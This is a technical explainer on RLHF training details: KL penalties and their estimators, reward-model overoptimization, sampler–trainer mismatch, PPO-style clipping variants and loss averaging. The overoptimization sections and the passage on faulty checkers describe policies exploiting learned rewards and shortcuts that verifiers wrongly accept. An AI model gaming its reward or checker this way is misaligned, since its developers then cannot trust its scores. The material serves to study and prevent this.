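A reward model learns from comparisons between particular texts, and its scores are reliable only for similar text. The KL penalty keeps the policy near such text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), OpenAI's first RLHF paper on language models, used the penalty for two further purposes. It acted as an entropy bonus, because a policy near the reference model keeps some variety in its choices. It was also part of the definition of the style tasks, where labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

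The policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a simple form, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, one extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. As β approaches 0, all the probability goes to the top-scoring response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this "distribution collapse" and treats it as a flaw in the unpenalized objective. In the Bayesian reading, the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. With a very small β, even tiny differences in reward decide the outcome, and in a learned reward model those may be mostly error.

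### Overoptimization against a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can drift before its reward model becomes unreliable. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained policies with PPO against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

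The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept improving. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, measured from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The peak is at $\log d = a/b - 1$. By the same formula, the gold score is back where it started once the KL divergence reaches $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL.

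When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty's coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score without a measurable gain in the gold score, so they set the coefficient to zero in all their other PPO runs. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults.

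Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of KL coefficients for InstructGPT and found that values around 0.01 to 0.02 did best, while 0 and 2 both did poorly. The two findings are compatible if a run without a penalty continues past its peak, while a coefficient of 2 keeps the policy from learning much. On that reading, β is a convenient way to choose a stopping point and doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

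Later work extended the curve in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled up to 300,000 pairs for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold reward grew roughly as

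$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Drift beyond about $\log M$ brings no further benefit, and ten times as much data adds only $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats to the useful budget. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and a direct reweighting of responses, not PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so the formula doesn't give a KL target for a PPO run.

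### The adaptive controller and fixed coefficients

Setting β doesn't determine how far the policy will drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

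Suppose the target is 6 and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, and with a gain of 0.1 the coefficient β rises by 2 per cent. That is the largest change possible in one step, so doubling β takes at least 35 steps.

This slow response can cause trouble early in a run. The KL starts at zero, so β falls by 2 per cent per step until the KL reaches 80 per cent of the target. If that takes 100 steps, β drops to 13 per cent of its starting value, and the policy may overshoot the target while β climbs back. Something similar may have happened in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), in a PPO run that used the controller with an initial β of 0.05. The reward began to fall midway through training, which the paper attributes to the policy having moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward. Without KL control,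 PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher KL.

Fixed coefficients seem to have replaced the controller because they are simpler, not because of a decisive experiment. Ziegler and colleagues wanted comparable runs, which matters less to a developer training one model. With the controller, the developer has to choose a KL target instead of β, and the best target depends on the quality of the reward model. Changing β during a run also changes the returns the critic is trained to predict, since they include the KL penalties. PyTorch still offers the controller as *AdaptiveKLController*, with settings for the target and for a "horizon" that controls how quickly β changes.

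A fixed coefficient from one project is a poor guide for another because the right value depends on the scale of the reward and the length of the responses. Length matters because the penalty in the reward adds up over tokens. If the policy drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 50-token summary has a total KL of 0.5 nats, and at β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.01. A 5,000-token solution has a KL of 50 nats and a penalty of 1.0, as much as the entire reward for a correct answer. This β, the best setting for InstructGPT, could therefore stop a reasoning model from learning. A fixed KL target has the same weakness, since 8 nats is 0.33 per token over 24 tokens but only 0.0016 over 5,000.

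### Placement and estimators

PPO-based RLHF includes the KL penalty in the reward and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The penalty affects the policy through the advantages, so at λ = 1 each token's update reflects the divergence from the reference model at that token and all later ones. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it, so each token's update reflects only the divergence at that token.

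Computing the exact KL divergence of a whole response would require summing over every possible response, so the code estimates it from sampled tokens. Let $q$ be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. The common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \log q.$$

The KL cost in InstructGPT's reward is $k_1$, which can be negative. GRPO uses $k_3$, which is never negative and usually varies less.

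A policy that chooses between two tokens is enough to compare them. Suppose it gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The exact KL divergence is 0.193. Its gradient with respect to the policy's raw score for A is 0.222, and reducing the divergence means moving against the gradient, toward a lower probability for A. For each estimator, the average gradient depends on where the code puts it:

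| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Average gradient, in the reward | Average gradient, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

An estimator can therefore have the right average value and still push the policy the wrong way. When $k_3$ is used in the reward, it penalizes B more than A because B's probability has changed by a larger factor. The policy then uses B even less and moves further from the reference model. When $k_1$ is used in the loss, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

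*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the general results for the loss. When used in the loss, $k_2$ has the right gradient even though its value is wrong, while $k_3$ has the gradient of the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The $k_3$ gradient still pulls the policy back, but with a different strength. The $k_2$ gradient is correct for the drift at one token but ignores how that token changes the drift later in the response, a limit that the two-token example doesn't show.

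Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with checked answers, using RLOO and coefficients from 0.05 to 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable at several coefficients. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

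Of these two, $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage on mathematics and college science questions was 6 and 19 per cent for Qwen, and 16 and 4 per cent for Llama. Part of this advantage may come from the penalty's strength rather than its correctness, because the same β doesn't impose the same restraint in the two positions, and lower values of β did better with both.

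A comparison at equal KL would separate the two explanations. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) comes close by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics and plotting training reward against KL. One estimate that penalizes forward KL and another that penalizes reverse KL gave similar curves, probably because they nearly agree when drift is small. The naive loss version, which enforces no penalty, was the least efficient. A developer should therefore avoid $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward. Otherwise $k_1$ in the reward is the better default, but a run with $k_3$ in the loss and little drift probably doesn't need changing.

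### Why reasoning recipes dropped the term

*DAPO* (2025), the critic-free recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, briefly argues for removing the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving far from the initial model, but a model learning long reasoning has to move far from it anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, since some of that drift could be useless or harmful. DAPO's ablations don't show whether removing the penalty helps, because they add five other changes to plain GRPO one by one and no step isolates the penalty.

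In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the KL penalty but kept PPO's critic. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with up to 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training was stable without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The policy took one step per batch of 8,192 responses, so each update averaged over an unusually large number of responses. DAPO also trained without the penalty, and its policy took 16 steps per batch. The two projects are good evidence that long reasoning runs can be stable without a KL penalty.

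The ablations in Open-Reasoner-Zero are weaker evidence that the KL penalty does harm. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, says they suggest that the penalty can significantly limit how much responses lengthen. Longer responses are not necessarily better, though length and accuracy rose together in these runs.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more direct test, on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The team took a checkpoint from the end of the first training stage and added a $k_3$ loss in the second. The KL divergence fell quickly toward zero, and the AIME 2024 score leveled off. Since the divergence started above zero, the reference model was evidently older than the checkpoint, and the penalty was undoing the first stage's changes. This is a strong reason not to keep an old reference model, but it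 doesn't show how a penalty would have affected training with the checkpoint itself as the reference.

The survey lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the recipes that omit the KL penalty, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it and still improved substantially. GLM-5's reasoning stage omitted it in 2026. *Group Causal Policy Optimization for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) found in an ablation that removing a KL term hurt reasoning, with coefficients tuned between 0.02 and 0.08. But that term was an extra component of the paper's own method, so the result is only weak evidence about the ordinary penalty.

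The clearest recent case for keeping the penalty comes from asynchronous training, which uses out-of-date responses. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles under heavy delay. Runs without a penalty were unstable, but a coefficient of only 0.005 stabilized them, with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. The checker was exact, so reward errors can't explain the benefit. A developer who drops the penalty from a synchronous recipe should retest that choice before making the recipe asynchronous.

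### Resetting the reference model

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty in long runs to maintain variety, stabilize training and reduce overfitting to misleading rewards. As training went on, the KL term took up a growing share of the loss and the policy's updates shrank. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's running averages.

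The gradient shows why a reset helps. With $k_3$ in the loss, each token's log-probability gradient has a weight made up of the usual advantage term plus

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)} - 1\right).$$

If the reference model gives a token ten times the policy's probability, the added weight is $9\beta$, and it pushes the policy's probability back up whether or not the token helped. Resetting the reference model to the current policy removes this push by making the ratio of their probabilities 1 for every token. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* credits the technique to ProRL and reports that standard runs with verifiable rewards stall after a few hundred steps as drift from the fixed reference accumulates.

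If the reference model is reset during training, the KL penalty still slows the policy between resets but no longer limits its total drift from the original model. This is acceptable when answers can be checked directly, because a correct answer stays correct however far the policy moves. With a learned reward model, each reset lets the policy move further into text unlike the reward model's training data.

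Ziegler and colleagues also allowed more drift by updating the reward model. In their online setup, labelers judged new samples from the policy throughout the run, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. On the Reddit summarization task, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to reset the reference model in preference-based RLHF should budget for new labels too.

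### Faulty checkers and drift in other abilities

DAPO's team rewrote their problems so that every answer was an integer, which is easy to check. With rewards that reliable, the KL penalty's original purpose mostly disappears. But few tasks allow such exact checking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that the checker is usually a proxy, such as a rubric, a judge model or a hand-built program. In its experiments, 4-billion-parameter models were trained to explain the decisions of machine-readable rules, a task for which an exact verifier exists. Seven deliberately weakened checkers supplied the training reward. Some checked only outcomes, used outdated rules or left the judgment to a language model. The exact verifier also scored every rollout, so the researchers could track how far the rewarded score diverged from the true score at each step.

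A KL penalty gives only limited protection against errors in the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for an idealized form of training, that the penalty limits how much the probability of exploiting the checker can change, but not whether it rises or falls. The probability is guaranteed to stay small only if the reference model rarely exploits the checker and the KL bound is small.

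The KL penalty can be a weak guard against cheating. If the reference model writes a certain kind of response with probability $p$, training the policy to write it every time raises the KL divergence to at least $\log(1/p)$ nats. For a correct method that appears in 5 per cent of the reference model's responses, this minimum is 3.0 nats. For a shortcut that the checker wrongly accepts and that appears in 20 per cent of responses, it is only 1.6 nats, so the penalty favors the shortcut. Even for a shortcut that appears once in a thousand responses, the minimum is 6.9 nats, far below the 50 nats of drift in the 5,000-token example. A KL limit loose enough for long reasoning is usually loose enough for cheating, so repairing the checker is the better use of effort.

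Drift may also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. The KL penalty addresses this only indirectly, because the code computes it on the training prompts. When a model trains on mathematics, the penalty applies to drift in its mathematics answers but not to changes in its translations. InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tasks during RLHF, and Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text worked better than raising the KL coefficient. In Shah and colleagues' Qwen runs, a higher β lowered scores on college science questions as well as on mathematics. Those runs lasted only 250 steps, and mathematical training may improve the science answers, so the results don't rule out losses elsewhere. But they suggest that developers should test other abilities directly rather than rely on β to preserve them.

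### Deciding whether to keep the penalty

1. Start from the ways in which the reward can be wrong. With a reward model, a judge model or a rubric, begin with a penalty. With exact answer checks and synchronous training, begin without one. With exact checks and asynchronous training, compare no penalty with a small one.
2. Choose an independent measure before training. For a learned reward this could be human ratings or a stronger judge on a few hundred responses. For a checker it could be a manual reading of responses that passed. Add a few tests of abilities outside the training data.
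3. Log the KL divergence even if β is 0. A sample of responses is enough, and the reference model can score them outside the training loop.
4. Try β = 0 and two or three values about ten times apart. Compare the runs' best checkpoints and plot the independent score against KL. If all the runs fall on one curve, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, early stopping would do the same job.
5. If the penalty stalls a run whose independent score is still improving, lower β or reset the reference model. If the independent score is falling, a reset will make things worse.

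The third step has some experimental support. In *LLMZero* (2026), language-model agents choose the settings for reinforcement learning runs. When the agents could see only the reward, and not the KL divergence, entropy, gradient norms, clipping rates or response lengths, the average test score fell from 61.5 to 49.5 per cent. The test removed all these signals together, so how much of the drop was due to losing KL is unknown.

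No single KL value marks a failed run. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded runs that ended above 20 because higher values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. In a long reasoning run, 20 nats could be harmless. Changes over time and disagreements between measures are more informative:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
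|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while the independent score falls | The policy is exploiting the reward | Return to the best checkpoint, then fix the reward or raise β |
| KL falls toward zero and test scores stall | β is too high, or the reference model is older than the starting policy | Lower β or reset the reference model |
| The reward falls midway as the KL cost grows | The penalty dominates, perhaps because a controller overshot | Use a lower, fixed β |
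| The penalty grows mainly because responses get longer | The cost adds up over tokens | Track KL per token and lower β |
| KL rises as fast with the penalty as without it | The code differentiates $k_1$ in the loss | Move $k_1$ to the reward |
| Training collapses only when the penalty is on | The code uses $k_3$ in the reward | Replace it with $k_1$ |

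## Log-probabilities, masks, clipping and loss averaging

The KL penalty, the probability ratio and the policy gradient all depend on the log-probability of each sampled token. An error in that log-probability affects all three, with or without a critic, and training usually continues without an error message. Lambert considers such silent mistakes harder to deal with than errors in the mathematics.

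### Dividing by the temperature

Training code has to divide the raw token scores by the sampling temperature, as the sampler does. Hugging Face's 2024 summarization runs used a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, if the only two tokens, A and B, have raw scores of 1 and 0, the sampler picks A with probability 0.807, but training code that skips the division computes 0.731.

This mistake biases the policy gradient. If every response had the same advantage of 1, the updates for A and B should cancel on average, which is why subtracting a baseline is normally harmless. With the mistake, the average gradient on A's raw score is $0.807 - 0.731 = 0.076$, so the updates tend to make A more likely even though it earned no more than B. This bias could explain why the KL divergence rose too fast when the Hugging Face team left out the division in 2023.

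The probability ratio doesn't reveal the mistake if the training code computes both of its probabilities, because neither includes the division. Comparing the training code's probabilities with the sampler's does reveal it. The ratio is $0.731/0.807 = 0.91$ for A and $0.269/0.193 = 1.39$ for B. The average ratio is no help, because for any training policy $\pi$ and sampling distribution $\mu$,

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} = \sum_a \pi(a) = 1,$$

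provided the sampler can produce every token. A developer therefore has to look at the spread of the ratios. The average does reveal a different mistake. If the sampler keeps only the tokens that cover the top 95 per cent of the probability, the average ratio is 0.95. OpenAI's 2019 code sampled from the whole vocabulary, which avoids this problem.

### Padding, positions and the end marker

A batch is a rectangular array, so the code fills shorter texts with padding tokens. The model must ignore these tokens in attention, and the code must leave them out of the position count. In an example from Hugging Face's 2023 catalogue, a one-token prompt is followed by two padding tokens and a three-token response. OpenAI's code numbers the six positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the response starts at position 1, as it would without padding. If the code counted the padding, the response would start at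 position 3, and GPT-2's probabilities for the same text would vary with the amount of padding.

If the positions aren't corrected for padding, a response's log-probability changes when it shares a batch with longer responses. Correcting the positions twice is also harmful. Hugging Face's generation function already adjusts them, and according to a comment in the team's code, generation collapsed when they also passed in the adjusted positions. A tiny difference is normal. Padding on the left instead of the right changed the average score of the 2024 team's largest reward model by 0.0005.

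A separate mask selects the tokens that contribute to the loss. It should include only tokens the policy wrote, which excludes the prompt, the padding and, for an agent, the output of its commands. Lambert lists several silent bugs of this kind:

- The loss includes prompt tokens or padding, so the policy trains on text it didn't choose.
- PPO code puts the reward in the last column of the array instead of at the last generated token. The logged reward looks normal, but in a padded batch it may never reach the shorter responses.
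- The code uses stored log-probabilities as the current ones, so the ratio stays near 1 and clipping never takes effect.

The model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the code has to shift either the outputs or the tokens by one position before pairing them. Without the shift, the average log-probability per token is far below the sampler's.

GPT-2 has no padding token because its pretraining packed texts end to end, so many developers use the end-of-text marker for padding. A mask that removes all padding then also removes the real end marker. According to the 2024 catalogue, models fine-tuned this way often kept writing without stopping. In reinforcement learning, the same mask removes the decision to stop from the policy's update. In the logs, a growing share of responses reaches the length limit. A separate padding token fixes this, as does a mask based on each response's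 length.

### Dropout and Adam's first steps

With dropout on, two passes over the same text give different log-probabilities. If a token's log-probability is 0.2 higher on the second pass, its ratio is $e^{0.2} = 1.22$, which is past PPO's usual limit even though the policy hasn't changed. The logs will then show a nonzero *clip fraction*, the share of tokens that hit the clipping limit, before the first update. Both Hugging Face teams turned dropout off, as OpenAI had. Adapters, which are small trainable layers added to a frozen model, have their own dropout setting that can bring it back.

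Adam's constant ε causes problems in the first updates, when PyTorch gives it much less weight than TensorFlow does. If ε and a parameter's gradient are both 0.00001, the first step moves the parameter by half the learning rate in PyTorch and by 3 per cent of it in TensorFlow. With PyTorch's much smaller default ε, the parameter moves by 99.9 per cent of the learning rate. The constant therefore controls how far parameters move at the start of a run when their gradients are tiny and may be mostly noise.

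When the Hugging Face team replayed OpenAI's data, the clip fraction after two epochs was 2.0 per cent with PyTorch's Adam and 0.5 per cent with TensorFlow's. The largest fall in a token's probability was 60 per cent with PyTorch and 26 per cent with TensorFlow. In one GPT-2 XL run with PyTorch's Adam, the KL divergence reached 17.5. If KL and the clip fraction spike in the first updates and then settle, a larger Adam ε or a short learning-rate warm-up is worth trying.

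### When the ratio no longer starts at 1

Before any update, the old and new policies are the same, so the probability ratio should be exactly 1. Checking this used to be a good test for dropout and padding errors. In many current systems the test fails even when the code is correct, because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. A common pair is vLLM for fast generation and FSDP for training across many GPUs.

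The two programs can load the same weights and still compute different probabilities for the same token. verl's *Rollout Correction* documentation page lists differences in numerical precision and software as causes. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, stores a raw score near 20 only to the nearest 0.125, so rounding can move the score by up to 0.06 and change the token's odds by about 6 per cent. Yao, Liu and colleagues reported far larger differences in 2025, with vLLM giving certain tokens a probability of 1 and FSDP giving them 0. Slides from a lecture by Yao show the same maximum difference for two Qwen2.5-based models, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

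Small errors in token log-probabilities also add up over a response. If the errors are independent and typically 0.01 per token, the probability of a 10-token response is typically off by 3 per cent and that of a 1,000-token response by 37 per cent.

Many libraries recompute the old log-probabilities with the training program. The ratio then starts at 1 again, but only because the same program computed both log-probabilities. The responses were still sampled from a different distribution, as in the temperature example.

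Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each token's update by $w = \pi/\mu$, its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the sampler. A few tokens have very large weights, which makes the update noisy. *Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) replaces $w$ with $\min(w, C)$ for some cap $C$. IcePop-style masking instead drops any token whose weight is outside a set range. Wei and colleagues use a range of 0.5 to 5. The table compares the weights for four invented tokens, with $C = 2$ for TIS:

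| Probability in sampler | Probability in training program | Old value recomputed | Full weight | TIS | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The evidence on TIS is mixed. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that it improved ordinary BF16 training and kept training stable even when the sampler used heavily compressed weights. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that runs with TIS collapsed earlier than the same methods with full weights, on the small test later used for BPCO. They suspect that the cap mostly weakens updates to rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. Both results can be true, since TIS can be better than no correction but worse than the full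 weight.

The evidence for masking is less direct. Wei and colleagues used a mask in both their PPO and GRPO runs, so their comparison doesn't test the mask itself. Qi and colleagues' experiments give some indirect support. They took an unstable method with full weights and blocked updates only when the advantage was negative and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, at most 0.5 per cent of the total, stabilized training, but a looser threshold of 0.8 did not.

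The same experiments suggest measuring the policy's movement from the sampler's probabilities. When Qi and colleagues measured it from recomputed probabilities, a previously stable method collapsed as the two programs' probabilities diverged. Skipping the recomputation also saves about 25 per cent of training cost, by their estimate. However, the ratio then doesn't start at 1, so clipping may block some tokens before the first update.

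Developers can also reduce the mismatch at its source. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) kept the last layer, which produces the raw scores, in 32-bit precision in both programs when training a 15-billion-parameter model. The higher precision targets the rounding error described above, but they don't report a run without it. Mixture-of-experts models need more care because they send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and a small numerical difference can change which ones. Rollout router replay records which subnetworks the sampler used and reuses those choices in training.

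### Five ways to limit an update

PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, which restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. These rare tokens often matter most for exploration, because new lines of reasoning may start with them.

DAPO's Clip-Higher keeps the lower clipping limit at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28. If every batch raised a token's probability exactly to the upper limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 16 batches instead of 22. The strongest evidence for the higher limit is that VAPO's score dropped sharply without it. Qi and colleagues got a different result with a 1.7-billion-parameter model when they removed limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing the upper limit kept the policy's choices varied but barely sped up learning. Removing the lower limit sped up learning at first, until the policy lost its variety. Removing both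 worked best. Loosening the upper limit may therefore do more to preserve variety over a long run than to speed up learning.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applies one limit to the whole response. It replaces the token ratios $\rho_t$ with their geometric mean,

$$s = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \rho_t\right), \qquad \min\big(s\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(s,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

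The argument for GSPO is that the reward applies to the whole response, so the limit should apply to the whole response too. Averaging also removes most of the noise from single tokens. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 8 and the rest have 1, then $s$ is 1.002. The true importance weight is the product of the ratios, which is 8, so GSPO's correction is less noisy but no longer exact. GSPO also needs a much tighter limit than PPO, because $s$ reaches 1.2 only if the tokens become 20 per cent more likely on average.

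Pardinas and colleagues used GSPO with Clip-Higher's uneven clipping limits on five kinds of tasks. Their model beat its starting point on four benchmarks, with outputs 30 to 50 per cent shorter. These results show that GSPO can work in a current recipe, but not how much it contributed, because the recipe also had a length penalty and the team didn't compare GSPO with another update rule.

MiniMax's CISPO lets every token keep a gradient. It clips the ratio, treats the result as a fixed number, and uses it to weight the ordinary policy gradient:

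$$\mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big]\,\hat A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where sg means that no gradient passes through the bracket. A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5 gets no gradient from PPO at ε = 0.2, but CISPO gives it a weight of 1.2. The weight is bounded, but nothing stops the policy from moving further in the same direction. CISPO collapsed in Qi and colleagues' small test and again in one of their runs with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. These results come from researchers proposing a rival method, though they tried CISPO in several settings.

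Their own method, DPPO, limits the absolute change in a token's probability. In its simplest form, it removes the update for a token if

$$|\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \mu(a_t \mid s_t)| > \delta$$

and the update would move the probability further away from the sampler's. Updates that bring it back always remain. As Qi and colleagues point out in the BPCO paper, this amounts to PPO with the fixed ε replaced by $\varepsilon/\mu(a_t \mid s_t)$. The table applies each rule to a rare token that doubles in probability and a common one that loses 0.19, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1:

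| Rule | Rises from 0.01 to 0.02, positive advantage | Falls from 0.99 to 0.80, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Blocked | Allowed |
| Clip-Higher | Blocked | Allowed |
| GSPO | Allowed unless the whole response has moved too far | Allowed unless the whole response has moved too far |
| CISPO | Allowed, with the weight cut from 2 to 1.2 | Allowed |
| DPPO | Allowed | Blocked |

The theoretical justification for DPPO is too weak for choosing δ. For a response of $T$ tokens and rewards no larger than 1, Qi and colleagues prove that the improvement predicted from the sampled data is wrong by at most $2T(T-1)D^2$, where $D$ is the largest change in the next-token distribution at any point. With 1,000 tokens and $D = 0.001$, that bound is about 2, which is larger than any possible improvement when rewards are 0 or 1. In practice δ has to be far larger than 0.001, so the support for DPPO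 comes from experiments.

In five mathematics set-ups with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more steadily than CISPO and GRPO with Clip-Higher. DPPO without router replay also beat the other two methods with router replay. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one made little difference, so tracking the sampled token is enough.

DPPO also raised learned reward-model scores faster than GRPO did in two preference-based runs. Some of that gain could be overoptimization, but one of the resulting models also had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from the method's inventors. The BPCO result, in which DPPO was stable and PPO collapsed, doesn't independently confirm it, because it came from the same small test and the same lead researcher.

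Later papers accept DPPO's basic idea but criticize its details. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes DPPO for using the same limit at every position, even though a change early in a response affects everything after it. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO still determines the direction of movement from the sampled token alone.

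Developers have little reason to switch to DPPO if they take one step per batch of fresh responses and the mismatch between programs stays small. If they take several steps per batch or the responses are delayed, DPPO is worth trying first, since it changes only a few lines of code.

### Averaging over 10 and 1,000 tokens

The code computes a loss for each token and has to combine these into one number. GRPO averages within each response and then across responses. DAPO averages over all tokens in the batch. Dr. GRPO adds up the tokens and divides by a constant, such as the maximum length. For a batch with one response of 10 tokens and another of 1,000, and a maximum length of 1,000, the weights are:

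| Average | Weight of each token in the short response | Weight of each token in the long response | Total for the short response | Total for the long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per token | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| Constant divisor | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

If one response is 100 times as long as another, averaging the loss per response gives each of its tokens a hundredth of the weight. Lambert warns that this can bias a model against long answers, which is true for correct responses because short ones get a stronger push per token. Among incorrect responses, the bias favors long ones because they get a smaller penalty per token. Dr. GRPO dropped the division by length for this reason. VAPO's ablation also supports weighting all tokens equally, since its score fell without it.

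The gradient of GSPO's ratio contains the factor $1/T$, where $T$ is the response length, so GSPO averages per response regardless of how the loss code averages afterwards. Switching from DAPO to GSPO therefore changes the averaging as well as the clipping.

Splitting a batch across GPUs can silently change the average. If one GPU holds the short response and another the long one, and each averages over its own tokens before the two gradients are averaged, the token weights are again 0.05 for the short response and 0.0005 for the long one, even with the loss set to "per token". The code has to divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

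A constant divisor avoids this problem and is the best default. The policy gradient is a sum over tokens, so dividing by a constant only rescales it, and Adam cancels most of the rescaling. Long responses still contribute more to the total, which is correct for a sum over tokens, but a few very long ones can dominate a small batch.

### Debugging in order

Each check below assumes that the earlier ones have passed. The first four need no training.

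1. Print a few responses with their loss masks. The first included token should be the first one the policy wrote, and the last should be the end marker, if there is one. In PPO, the reward should be at that last token.
2. Score the same batch twice with the training program. If the log-probabilities differ by more than numerical noise, look for dropout.
3. Score one response alone and then in a batch with longer ones. A clear difference points to the attention mask or the position indices.
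4. Compare the training program's log-probabilities with the sampler's, using identical weights, first at temperature 1 and then at the training temperature. If a large gap appears only in the second comparison, one side is missing the division. Check whether the sampler reports its values from before or after dividing.
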